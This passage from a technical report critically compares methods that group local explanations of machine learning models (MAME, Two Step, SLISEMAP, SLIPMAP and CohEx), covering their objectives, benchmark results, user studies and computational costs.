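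Two groups can merge only along a link, so with this chain every group is an unbroken stretch of the sorted predictions. On the switching function, the example instances come in the order c, b, a, with outputs of −1.7, −0.1 and 0.7. Instances a and c follow the same formula, but they can share a group only if it also includes b, which follows the other formula. Outputs have the same distribution under both formulas, so any long stretch contains the two regimes in about equal shares. A regression on such a group gives $X_1$ to $X_4$ equal coefficients, as the global surrogate does. MAME with this chain therefore can't recover the two regimes, however well it fits the explanations.

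*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* acknowledges that the links bias the tree and says users should construct them carefully. It mentions linking instances with similar inputs but doesn't test this. Such links would bring back the assumption behind cluster-then-explain, though only for linked pairs. Linking every pair would avoid the assumption, but 5,000 instances have about 12.5 million pairs.

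### The non-expansion lemma

The paper supports the tree with a lemma that, for any linked pair, the distance between the two explanations cannot grow when $\beta$ increases. Explanations that have merged would then stay merged at every higher level.

The lemma covers exact solutions, but MAME uses approximate ones. It makes one pass of updates for each value of $\beta$, then multiplies $\beta$ by a number such as 1.01 and continues from where it stopped. A separate theorem shows that the approximate solutions approach the exact ones as this multiplier approaches 1 and the starting value of $\beta$ approaches 0. The lemma also does not address fidelity, since the links can pull two explanations together even if the model follows different rules at the two instances.

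As stated, the lemma is also too strong. The proof sketch in an earlier version of *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* shows that the weighted sum of the distances cannot grow, but one distance can still grow while others shrink. Suppose three instances have slopes 0, 1 and 2, all with $A=1$, and the link between the first two has weight 3 while the link between the last two has weight 1. At $\beta=0.2$ the slopes are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.9. The stronger link pulls the second slope away from the third, so the gap between them grows from 1 to 1.1. This can't happen when each instance has a single slope and the links form an equally weighted chain, because the pulls on a slope from its two sides at worst cancel.

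MAME still produces a tree because the algorithm never undoes a merge, so the tree doesn't depend on the lemma. But a group may contain explanations that an exact solution would have separated again.

### Two Step: the same penalty without fidelity

The paper's main baseline, Two Step, is a form of explain-then-cluster. It computes all the LIME explanations first, then merges them by minimising

$$\sum_i\lVert\theta_i-\hat\theta_i\rVert_2^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert_2 .$$

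This is MAME's objective with every $A_i$ replaced by the identity matrix, as in the right-hand column of the table above. Two Step measures how far an explanation moves from LIME's, but not how much fidelity it loses by moving. Both methods used the same links and the same kind of algorithm, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of joint fitting than comparing GIME with its baselines does.

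MAME and Two Step also differ in how they explain each group. MAME refits an explanation to the group's pooled samples, while Two Step takes the median of the members' explanations. Part of MAME's advantage may come from this refitting, which an analyst could just as easily apply to Two Step's groups.

The other difference is in the LIME explanations. In the experiments on public datasets, each was fitted to only 10 altered copies, far fewer than LIME's usual 5,000. Ten copies cannot determine the slopes of 22 features, even if the lasso then keeps only five. MAME can use samples from linked instances to help determine them, since changing an explanation in a direction that its own samples don't cover doesn't increase its fitting error. Two Step treats every coefficient as equally certain. The small samples therefore favour joint fitting, and its advantage might shrink with more samples per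 instance.

### Infidelity and other measures

The IBM researchers used five datasets, covering fuel economy (Auto MPG), simulated employee records (Retention), home-equity credit (HELOC), simulated waves (Waveform) and air-travel queries (ATIS). They trained a random forest and a neural network on each. They also tested SP-LIME, the procedure from the original LIME paper that selects a diverse subset of LIME's explanations.

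Their main measure is explanation infidelity, which compares a test instance $x$ with a baseline input $x_0$:

$$\bigl((x-x_0)^\top\theta(x)-(f(x)-f(x_0))\bigr)^2 .$$

This measure is low if the explanation correctly predicts how much the output changes between the two inputs. The table gives averages over the test instances and over all levels of the tree (for SP-LIME, all subset sizes instead of tree levels).

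| Dataset | Forest: MAME | Forest: Two Step | Forest: SP-LIME | Network: MAME | Network: Two Step | Network: SP-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 37.20 | 37.02 | 38.91 | 491.06 | 493.33 | 593.86 |
| Retention | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| HELOC | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Waveform | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| ATIS | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

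MAME had lower infidelity than Two Step for all five networks but for only two of the five forests. Two Step did better on the Auto MPG and ATIS forests, and the two methods tied on the HELOC forest, where SP-LIME did better than both. On average, MAME's infidelity was 8% below Two Step's for the networks and 2% below for the forests.

These gains are small compared with the errors that remain. The network's figure of 491 on Auto MPG corresponds to a typical error of 22 miles per gallon, and the forest's 0.60 on Waveform to an error of 0.77 in a probability. The averages over all levels also include levels with far more groups than anyone would read.

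Generalised fidelity is a more direct measure of how the methods perform with few groups. The earlier version of *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* defines it as the $R^2$ between the target model's predictions for test instances and the predictions given by the explanations of the nearest training instances. With few groups, MAME did best for the networks on the four classification datasets and about as well as Two Step on Auto MPG. For the forests, it did best on ATIS and Retention, and the results on the other three datasets were mixed. The paper suggests that the forests are easier to approximate with linear explanations, so a diverse selection of LIME explanations may be enough. These results come from a single random split of each dataset.

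A third test compared the importance of features in the explanations with the random forest's own importance scores. MAME had the highest correlation on HELOC and ATIS and tied with Two Step on Auto MPG. Two Step was ahead on Retention (0.88 to 0.84) and Waveform (0.65 to 0.61). In the earlier version, which used a rank correlation, Two Step's lead on Waveform was much larger (0.53 to 0.30).

### Two studies with people

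The first study involved 30 data scientists who were not experts in lending. For each method, ten of them saw four group explanations of a random forest trained on HELOC. For each of ten loan applications, participants then chose the most similar group and guessed the forest's predicted probability of repayment.

| Method | Mean squared error of the guess | Correct groups out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
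| MAME | 0.033 | 7.5 |
| Two Step | 0.109 | 0.7 |
| SP-LIME | 0.110 | 2.9 |

MAME's lead is far larger than in the infidelity table and is statistically significant on both measures. But random choice among four groups would give 2.5 correct answers, so Two Step's 0.7 means something consistently led participants to the wrong group. The correct group was the one whose feature contributions were closest to the applicant's. Participants saw the applicant's feature values but not the contributions, and matching on values can give a different group from matching on contributions.

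The errors in the guesses are also hard to interpret. Each display showed the average predicted probability for every group, so a participant who picked the right group could give a reasonable answer without using the explanation. If the forest's predictions all lay between 20% and 80%, answering 50% every time would give an error of at most 0.09, lower than that of participants using Two Step or SP-LIME. The study is good evidence that MAME's four groups were easier to use, but it doesn't establish that they followed the forest's rules more closely.

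The second study used sensor readings from 2,500 oil wells and a neural network that predicts one type of pump failure. An expert looked at the level of MAME's tree with four groups. Two of the groups seemed meaningful because both consisted mainly of the same type of pump, but from different manufacturers whose pumps behave differently.

The IBM researchers then added links based on the expert's knowledge of which manufacturers' pumps were similar. According to the published version of *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, all four of MAME's groups were now homogeneous, while Two Step's were mixed. The earlier version describes two large homogeneous groups and two small mixed ones. The study tested whether the groups reflected knowledge that the expert had supplied through the links. That is useful for someone who wants to impose a grouping, but it is little evidence of whether the network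 treats those pumps alike.

### The cost of one explanation per instance

MAME must keep updating all $N$ explanations until the end, even if the user will read only four. One pass takes on the order of $pN(p+N)$ operations for $p$ features, so when there are many more instances than features, doubling the number of instances roughly quadruples the work. Raising $\beta$ from the suggested starting value of $10^{-10}$ to 1 in steps of 1% takes about 2,300 passes. On Auto MPG, making one pass per value of $\beta$ was about ten times faster than solving the problem exactly at each value.

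The three smaller datasets took about ten minutes or less. ATIS, with 5,871 instances and 128 features, took about two hours with MAME, three with Two Step and 48 with SP-LIME. It also needed a machine with 250 GB of memory.

MAME gives a new instance the explanation of the nearest training instance, at whichever level the user has chosen. DLIME uses the same matching rule, so both methods have the same weakness near a boundary such as $X_6=0$. Unlike MAME, GIME learns the regions where its explanations apply, and it had lower errors than MAME on all three tabular datasets in Gao and colleagues' comparison.

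### SLISEMAP: neighbours on a map share a model

Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki (2022), in *SLISEMAP*, also fit one local model per instance, but they replace the fixed links with a map that the method learns. Each instance has a local model $g_i$ and a position on a plane. SLISEMAP chooses both by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}W_{ij}\,\ell\bigl(g_i(x_j),f(x_j)\bigr)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Omega(g_i),\qquad W_{ij}=\frac{e^{-D_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{-D_{ik}}},$$

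where $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$ on the map. Each local model has to predict the target model's outputs for its neighbours on the map, so an instance gains by moving to where the local models already predict it well.

MAME compares the coefficients of two explanations, and those coefficients depend on the units of the features. SLISEMAP instead compares predictions, by testing one instance's local model on another instance. It uses only real instances, not altered copies of them, and needs just one output from the target model for each.

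A fixed radius, the root-mean-square distance of the points from the origin, sets how local the models are. A very small radius makes all the points neighbours, so the models are nearly the same global surrogate, while a very large one leaves each model with only its own instance to fit. Björklund and colleagues found that values from 3 to 4 worked well and use 3.5 by default.

On the switching function, the ideal map has one tight cluster for each regime. A radius of 3.5 puts the clusters 7 apart, so each local model gives the other regime only about 0.1% of its weight and recovers its own regime's formula almost exactly. With a radius of 1, the other regime would get 12% of the weight. The slopes in the first regime would be 0.88 for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0.12 for $X_3$ and $X_4$, a blend like the one LIME produces near the boundary.

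The algorithm starts with a map made by principal component analysis of the inputs and fits local models to it. It then alternates between two steps. The first moves each instance, with its model, to the neighbourhood whose local models predict it best, which helps the algorithm escape poor local optima. The second adjusts all positions and models together by a gradient method.

Björklund and colleagues illustrate the result with the function $\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ and 99 instances that also have an irrelevant fourth feature. The inputs are pure noise, so principal component analysis shows no structure. SLISEMAP produces three clusters, one for each feature that can be the largest, and the local model in each cluster returns that feature. On Boston house-price data, the local models generally gave industrial land a weak positive effect, but in one cluster, where industry was more common, the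 effect was strongly negative.

### Why a position on the map is not a region

A cluster on the map need not correspond to a region of input space, because the objective does not require instances with similar inputs to be close on the map. In the ideal map of the switching function, a and b are at opposite ends although their inputs are only 0.2 apart, while a and c share a cluster. The axes have no meaning, because rotating the map does not change the objective. A user can see that a cluster exists but cannot read a condition such as $X_6\le0$ from the map.

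Separate clusters on the map may also have the same local model. If the target model is $3X_1+X_2$, one local model fits everywhere and every arrangement of the map is equally good, so clusters left over from the starting map would be meaningless. Björklund and colleagues guard against this on the Boston data by running k-means on the local models' coefficients and checking that the groups match the clusters on the map. Anyone who wants only a handful of explanations also needs this step, because SLISEMAP returns one per instance.

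Some instances have no unique position on the map. In the maximum example, an instance whose two largest features are equal fits two clusters equally well. Björklund and colleagues also found such instances in the Boston data, which later led Seppäläinen and colleagues to develop ExplainReduce. The map can reveal this ambiguity, which a single local explanation does not show. In the switching function, though, the formulas sometimes give nearly the same output by coincidence, and SLISEMAP may then place an instance among those that follow the other formula.

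To place a new instance, SLISEMAP needs both its features and the target model's output. It finds the neighbourhood whose local models come closest to that output, then adjusts the new position and fits a new local model while leaving the others unchanged. The result explains a prediction the user already has, but it can't help the user predict the model's output, which is what generalised fidelity measures.

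### Evidence for learning the map and models together

Björklund and colleagues tested whether the map and the models need to be learned together. They took maps from ten other methods, including t-SNE and UMAP, and fitted local models to them without moving any points. This follows the order of cluster-then-explain, with a map in place of clusters. The table shows how well each local model predicted the nearest 20% of instances on its map, using the best of the ten maps for each measure. Coverage is the share of those neighbours that the model predicted with an error below a fixed threshold.

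| Dataset | Error, SLISEMAP | Error, best fixed map | Coverage, SLISEMAP | Coverage, best fixed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.02 | 0.07 | 73% | 33% |
| Spam | 0.31 | 2.07 | 86% | 41% |
| Synthetic, three rules | 0.13 | 7.18 | 98% | 37% |

SLISEMAP's gains are much larger than MAME's over Two Step, but its baselines are weaker. Nearly all of the fixed maps don't use the outputs, so they can't detect a change of rule. A map of finished local explanations would be a closer equivalent of Two Step, but the comparison doesn't include one.

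SLISEMAP also used the outputs of all the instances in this test to place them. This matters most in the synthetic data, where three groups follow different linear rules but have almost completely overlapping inputs. SLISEMAP can separate the groups because an instance's output shows which rule applies. Someone who knew only a new instance's inputs would have little basis for choosing among the three explanations, even if the clusters on the map were clear.

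Björklund and colleagues also compared SLISEMAP with separate local explanations on four datasets. This time coverage was the share of the whole dataset that an average local model predicted well, with the threshold for "well" set so that a single global model covered 30%. SLISEMAP covered between 23% and 35%, SHAP between 8% and 24%, and LIME, without its usual conversion of numerical features into categories, between 9% and 27%. SLISE, an earlier method from the same group, scored highest, at 35% to 57%. For each instance, SLISE looks for the largest set of data that one sparse linear model can fit, and unlike SLISEMAP it doesn't have to arrange the instances on a plane.

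### SLIPMAP and larger datasets

SLISEMAP fits one local model per instance and tests each model on every instance, so time and memory grow with the square of the number of instances. With 1,000 instances, SLISEMAP took 160 seconds on the air quality data and 238 on spam, while the fixed maps took between 5 and 78 seconds.

One remedy is to learn the map from a sample and add the other instances afterwards. On most of the datasets Björklund and colleagues tested, a sample of a few hundred instances was enough for the local models to fit new instances about as well as those in the sample.

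SLIPMAP, a later variant, instead fixes the number of local models and assigns each one to a prototype, a point on the map that stands in for individual instances. With 50 prototypes and 10,000 instances, it computes 500,000 errors instead of 100 million, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of instances. In an article from the University of Helsinki, Lauri Seppäläinen, one of SLIPMAP's developers, says it also handles noisy data better and can serve as a predictive model. To make a prediction, however, it has to choose a local model before the output is known, so it again has to match the new instance by its inputs.

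## Recomputing explanations inside each group: CohEx

GIME, MAME and SLISEMAP revise groups and explanations together to improve the fit. CohEx, proposed by Meng and colleagues, does so for a different reason. Many local explanations compare an instance with background data, and Meng and colleagues argue that the right background for a group explanation is the group itself. Calculations below without a named source are original to this report.

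### The dependence argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A local explanation depends on the background data used to compute it.
2. A group's explanation should depend only on how the model behaves inside the group.
3. Each group's explanations should therefore use only its own members as background, so they change whenever the membership changes.
4. The groups should contain instances with similar explanations, so they depend on the explanations in turn. Neither can be settled first.

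SHAP values are known to depend on the background data, because SHAP estimates what a model would predict without knowing a feature by filling in values from other instances. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) prove that common versions of this procedure produce SHAP values that are averages of comparisons with single reference instances. In their example, a model rejects a loan application with a default risk of 0.28. The applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio each contribute 0.00 when the application is compared with all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it is compared only with accepted ones.

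Meng and colleagues require that a model's behaviour outside a group not affect explanations inside it. To support this requirement, they draw two models of a single feature that are identical inside the group and differ outside it. Suppose the feature is uniform on $[-1,1]$, the group is $x\ge0$, and the models are $x$ and $|x|$. With the whole dataset as background, the average SHAP value in the group is 0.5 for the first model and 0 for the second. With only the group as background, the SHAP value of an instance in the group is $x-0.5$ under both models.

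Whether an explanation should reflect the model's behaviour outside the group depends on what the user wants to know. In the earlier example of fever and cough, each symptom has a SHAP value of 30 for a patient with both. If the background contains only patients with both symptoms, the prediction never varies and both values are 0. Those values are accurate about differences within the group, but they don't help a doctor who asks why these patients are at high risk. For the rejected loan, Merrick and Taly chose accepted applications as the background, and a group of rejected applicants contains no accepted applications.

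Herbinger and colleagues provide independent evidence that recomputing helps to find groups. They tested GADGET, their tree method, on data with five regions, in which the slope of one feature depends on up to three others in sequence. GADGET found a median of five regions when it recomputed SHAP values after each split, and two when it did not. SHAP divides an interaction among all the features involved, so an interaction between many features has little influence on each SHAP value. Once a split has fixed one of those features, the remaining interaction involves fewer features and is easier to detect.

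But GADGET never revises an earlier split. Its success supports recomputing explanations as the groups form, which doesn't require alternating between revising the groups and revising the explanations. Another way to avoid the circular dependence between groups and explanations is to choose a local background before forming any groups. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian et al., 2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which weights background instances by their closeness to the instance being explained. An analyst could compute these values once and then cluster them. Near the edge of a group, the background would still include instances from outside it, so this would meet the locality requirement only approximately.

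### How CohEx forms its groups

CohEx picks $k$ instances at random as centres and assigns every instance to the nearest centre in input space. It then alternates between two steps:

- **Explaining:** CohEx recomputes the local explanation of every instance, using only the members of its group as background, and averages the explanations in each group.
- **Reclustering:** CohEx keeps these explanations fixed and looks for new centres that put instances with similar explanations in the same group.

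It stops when the loss has not fallen for a set number of rounds. The whole procedure then starts again from new random centres, and after several restarts CohEx returns the result with the lowest loss. For $N$ instances in groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$, the loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in X_j}\lVert\omega(X_j,x)-e_j\rVert^2+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\max(k-k^*,0)}{N}} .$$

Here $\omega(X_j,x)$ is the explanation of $x$ with group $X_j$ as background, and $e_j$ is the group's average explanation. The second term penalises using more groups than the $k^*$ the analyst expects, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

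Meng and colleagues call the reclustering step supervised clustering, whereas Lundberg and colleagues use that term for clustering the SHAP values themselves. CohEx assigns each instance to the nearest centre in input space and uses the explanations only to judge how good a set of centres is. The groups are therefore Voronoi cells, as in k-means, and the band model needs three of them. But a new instance can be matched to a group without first being explained.

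Eick, Zeidat and Zhao developed this version of supervised clustering for data with class labels in *Supervised Clustering* (2005). CohEx replaces the labels with explanations and uses one of their algorithms, SRIDHCR. At each step, SRIDHCR tries adding each instance that isn't a centre and removing each one that is, one at a time, then makes the change that lowers the loss most. On a dataset of 150 irises, it started with five random flowers as centres and ended with six, and the share of flowers belonging to the majority species of their cluster rose from 91.3% to 98.7%. Eick and colleagues ran the algorithm from 50 random starts on each dataset but still concluded that greedy algorithms like this one too often stop too early.

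Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the alternation may never converge. Reclustering in CohEx lowers the loss for the current explanations, but the explaining step then replaces them and can raise the loss again. This differs from GIME, where both steps lower the same objective. The stopping rule ensures that the program ends but doesn't guarantee a good solution.

For explanations that use no background data, such as plain gradients, recomputing returns the same values, so Meng and colleagues need only one pass. They warn that the result may fail the locality requirement, but a plain gradient already meets it except at the edge of a group, because it depends only on the model's behaviour immediately around an instance. The dependence argument therefore applies only to explanations that use background data.

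### Recomputed SHAP values on the switching function

If the groups match the regimes of the switching function, recomputing SHAP values within each group removes the leakage from the inactive formula. Among instances with $X_6\le0$, the model is $X_1+X_2$. With those instances as background, the SHAP values of instance a are 0.5 for $X_1$, 0.2 for $X_2$ and 0 for every other feature. With the whole dataset as background, $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_6$ also had nonzero values.

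However, if every member of a group also serves as background, averaging these values gives zero for every feature, in every group and for every model. Swapping instance $x$ and reference $r$ reverses every marginal contribution, and therefore the sign of every SHAP value, so the comparisons cancel in pairs. The formulas in the CohEx paper average the signed values, but the published explanations for the bicycle data aren't zero, so the implementation presumably averages absolute values.

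The groups with the lowest loss depend on whether SHAP values are computed once for the whole dataset (one pass) or recomputed inside each group. The table compares both methods for cuts of the switching function at zero.

| Feature cut at zero | Signed, one pass | Signed, recomputed | Absolute, one pass | Absolute, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X6 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| X1, X2, X3 or X4 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
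| X5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With signed values, the correct cut on $X_6$ never has the lowest loss, and recomputing gives it the highest loss of the three options. With absolute values, it has the lowest loss, but recomputing reduces its lead over the next best cut from 0.06 to 0.01.

The lead is smaller for two reasons. Without leakage, the active features get larger SHAP values, which vary more within each group. A cut on $X_1$ halves its range in each group, which shrinks its SHAP values. On this function, recomputing improves the explanations once the groups are right but makes the right groups harder to recognise. An analyst would do better to find the groups in one pass and recompute the explanations once at the end.

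### CohEx against a single pass

Meng and colleagues tested CohEx on three tasks, using four groups in each. The first was their toy problem, in which the target model, a decision tree of depth two, classifies patients by age and family history. In the second, a boosted tree model predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the season, the weather and similar information. In the third, a neural network recognises handwritten digits. The explanations for this third task came from DeepLIFT, a method that approximates SHAP values for neural networks.

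Besides the clustering loss above, they measured locality. They replaced some of the model's outputs outside a group with random ones, each with probability $p$, and recorded how much the group's explanation changed:

$$L_{\text{locality}}(p)=\mathbb E\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert e_j-\tilde e_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\tilde e_j$ is the explanation of group $j$ after the change. Lower is better for both measures.

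The most informative baseline, Hierarchical, computes the local explanations once and runs the same supervised clustering algorithm once. The table also includes results from the extended version of the paper, in which Meng and colleagues swapped LIME and SHAP on the patient and bicycle tasks.

| Task and explanation method | Clustering loss, one pass | Clustering loss, CohEx | Locality loss, one pass | Locality loss, CohEx |
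|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, LIME | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Patients, SHAP | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Bicycles, SHAP | 0.48 | 0.32 | 3.19 | 0.50 |
| Bicycles, LIME | 0.090 | 0.059 | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| Digits, DeepLIFT | 1.94 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

CohEx had lower losses in every row. The drop in locality loss on the bicycle data with SHAP, from 3.19 to 0.50, is far larger than the variation between runs. The drop in clustering loss is less certain, since the standard deviations were 0.12 for one pass and 0.10 for CohEx.

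This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the loop than any of GIME's did, because both methods use the same clustering algorithm and the same shape of region. But the single-pass baseline never recomputes its explanations, even for its final groups, so the gap between the two methods combines the effect of a better background with the effect of revising the groups. Recomputing the baseline's explanations once, for the groups it already found, would separate the two effects.

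CohEx's locality loss is nonzero because SHAP can evaluate the model at points outside a group even when it draws only on the group's members. SHAP uses hybrids that take some features from the instance and the rest from a reference. Suppose a group contains every point with $x_1+x_2>1$. The points $(0.9,0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.9)$ both belong to it, but their hybrid $(0.2,0.2)$ does not. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe the same problem with realistic data, where hybrids of two real instances can be unlike anything the model has seen. A narrower background makes such hybrids less common.

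On the patient task, CohEx also found a group where family history mattered more than age, a result that doesn't depend on these measures. The methods that kept the ordinary LIME explanations found no such group, because age was more important than family history in those explanations for almost all patients. Meng and colleagues argue that the group should exist because the decision boundary in this region is mainly a threshold on family history. This is the clearest case of recomputing revealing a rule that the original explanations hid, although it is a single region in a toy model.

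### Comparisons with REPID and VINE

The other baselines were versions of the tree method REPID and of VINE, which clusters explanations without considering the inputs. Meng and colleagues adapted REPID to use the same local explanations as the other methods. On the bicycle data with SHAP, the clustering loss was 1.16 for REPID, 0.66 for VINE and 0.32 for CohEx.

VINE's loss was higher than Hierarchical's 0.48, even though both used the same SHAP values and the same number of groups, and only Hierarchical had to keep its groups in separate regions of input space. A method free to group the explanations in any way should do at least as well as one with that restriction, so VINE must have stopped far from the best grouping, and beating it is weak evidence for CohEx.

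With SHAP on the patient task, the baselines VINE and REPID both had clustering losses of 0.0000, better than CohEx's 0.0091. A decision tree of depth two has at most four leaves, and its SHAP values depend only on which side of each threshold a patient falls. The patients therefore share a few distinct explanations, which REPID's four boxes can separate exactly. Meng and colleagues object that some of REPID's and VINE's groups had the same explanation, and that CohEx's were more nuanced. But if two groups follow the same rule, identical explanations are correct, and the analyst has asked for too many groups. CohEx still had a lower locality loss, 0.13 compared with 0.55 for both baselines.

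On the patient task with LIME, a version of REPID that reweighted the explanations had a clustering loss of 0.0005, slightly below CohEx's 0.0006. On the digits, its loss was 1.33 and CohEx's was 1.31, a negligible difference given CohEx's standard deviation of 0.30.

### Unstable groups and the cost of recomputing

Running CohEx twice on the same data can give quite different groups. Meng and colleagues measured this with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

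| Task and explanation method | CohEx | One pass | VINE | REPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, LIME | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Bicycles, SHAP | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Digits, DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

A user who reads four group explanations of the bicycle model might therefore see four rather different groups after running CohEx again. REPID always returns the same groups when the explanations are fixed, because it has no random step. Meng and colleagues attribute CohEx's instability to both the recomputing and the random search for centres. The search is probably the main cause, since the single pass does no recomputing yet was slightly less stable on all three tasks.

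Random variation in the explanations can be just as damaging. When Meng and colleagues replaced SHAP with LIME on the bicycle data, REPID's index fell from 1.00 to 0.02, and CohEx's fell to 0.

CohEx did much better on importance stability, Meng and colleagues' measure of how much a group's explanation changes when a random instance joins the group. On the bicycle data with SHAP, the squared change was 0.10 for CohEx and 2.60 for the single pass. CohEx's explanation of a given group is therefore quite robust, but another run may not produce the same group.

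CohEx also takes much more computation than explaining each instance once, because it explains every instance again in every round of every restart. With ten restarts of ten rounds each, it computes 100 explanations per instance. If each takes LIME's usual 5,000 queries, a dataset of 1,000 instances needs 500 million queries, compared with 5 million for a single pass. Meng and colleagues list the running time as a limitation, particularly for images, and suggest using fewer samples per explanation. That would make each explanation noisier, and with LIME the groups are already unstable.

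### Do the measures favour CohEx?

CohEx can change the explanations used to compute its loss, while the baselines can only group the explanations they start with. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that this is how CohEx gets a lower loss than VINE. They see the lower variance as a benefit of focusing on local structure, but explanations can also become more alike just by becoming smaller.

The earlier linear model $3X_1+X_2$ shows how. The average absolute SHAP values are 1.5 and 0.5, and the clustering loss with one group is 0.83. Cutting the data at $X_1=0$ without recomputing leaves the loss at 0.83, as it should, because the model follows one rule throughout. If SHAP uses each half as its own background, the loss falls to 0.27. We learn nothing about the model from this drop, which happens only because the cut halves the range of $X_1$ in each group and with it the size of that feature's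 SHAP values.

Recomputing gives both halves the same explanation, 0.75 and 0.5, and so avoids the false contrast that signed SHAP values produce for this model. But $X_2$'s share of the importance has risen from 25% to 40%, although its effect on the output has not changed. Meng and colleagues report a similar pattern on the bicycle data, where one feature dominated most of the baselines' group explanations, while CohEx gave more relative weight to the weaker features. They count this as an advantage of locality, but it could also arise because the dominant feature varies less within each group.

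Ghalebikesabi and colleagues prove that the values shrink to zero as a neighbourhood narrows, and they warn against comparing them directly with ordinary SHAP values. They suggest dividing each set of values by its standard deviation or by the sum of its absolute values. The measures in the CohEx paper include no such correction. The losses are squared, so reducing every importance on the bicycle data by 18% would be enough to lower the clustering loss from 0.48 to 0.32. The fall in locality loss would take a reduction of 60%, so shrinkage is less likely to explain all of it. But CohEx is designed to avoid outside data, so a low locality loss mainly confirms that it does.

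The same doubt applies to the digits. The network had learned all ten digits, but the explanations covered only 200 images of sevens and nines. CohEx's heatmaps for the eight absent digits were fainter than those of the other methods, and Meng and colleagues present this as a sign that its explanations suit the task better. But a narrower background would tend to make all ten heatmaps fainter, so we would need to know whether those for seven and nine faded less.

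Clustering loss, locality loss and importance stability do not test whether an explanation describes the model correctly. An explanation method that returned zero for every feature of every instance would score perfectly on all three. Generalised fidelity would test this, but the analyst would first have to fit a surrogate to each group. The analyst could fit the same kind of surrogate to the final groups of CohEx, the single pass and REPID, then compare the errors on unseen instances to see whether CohEx finds better groups or only smaller explanations.
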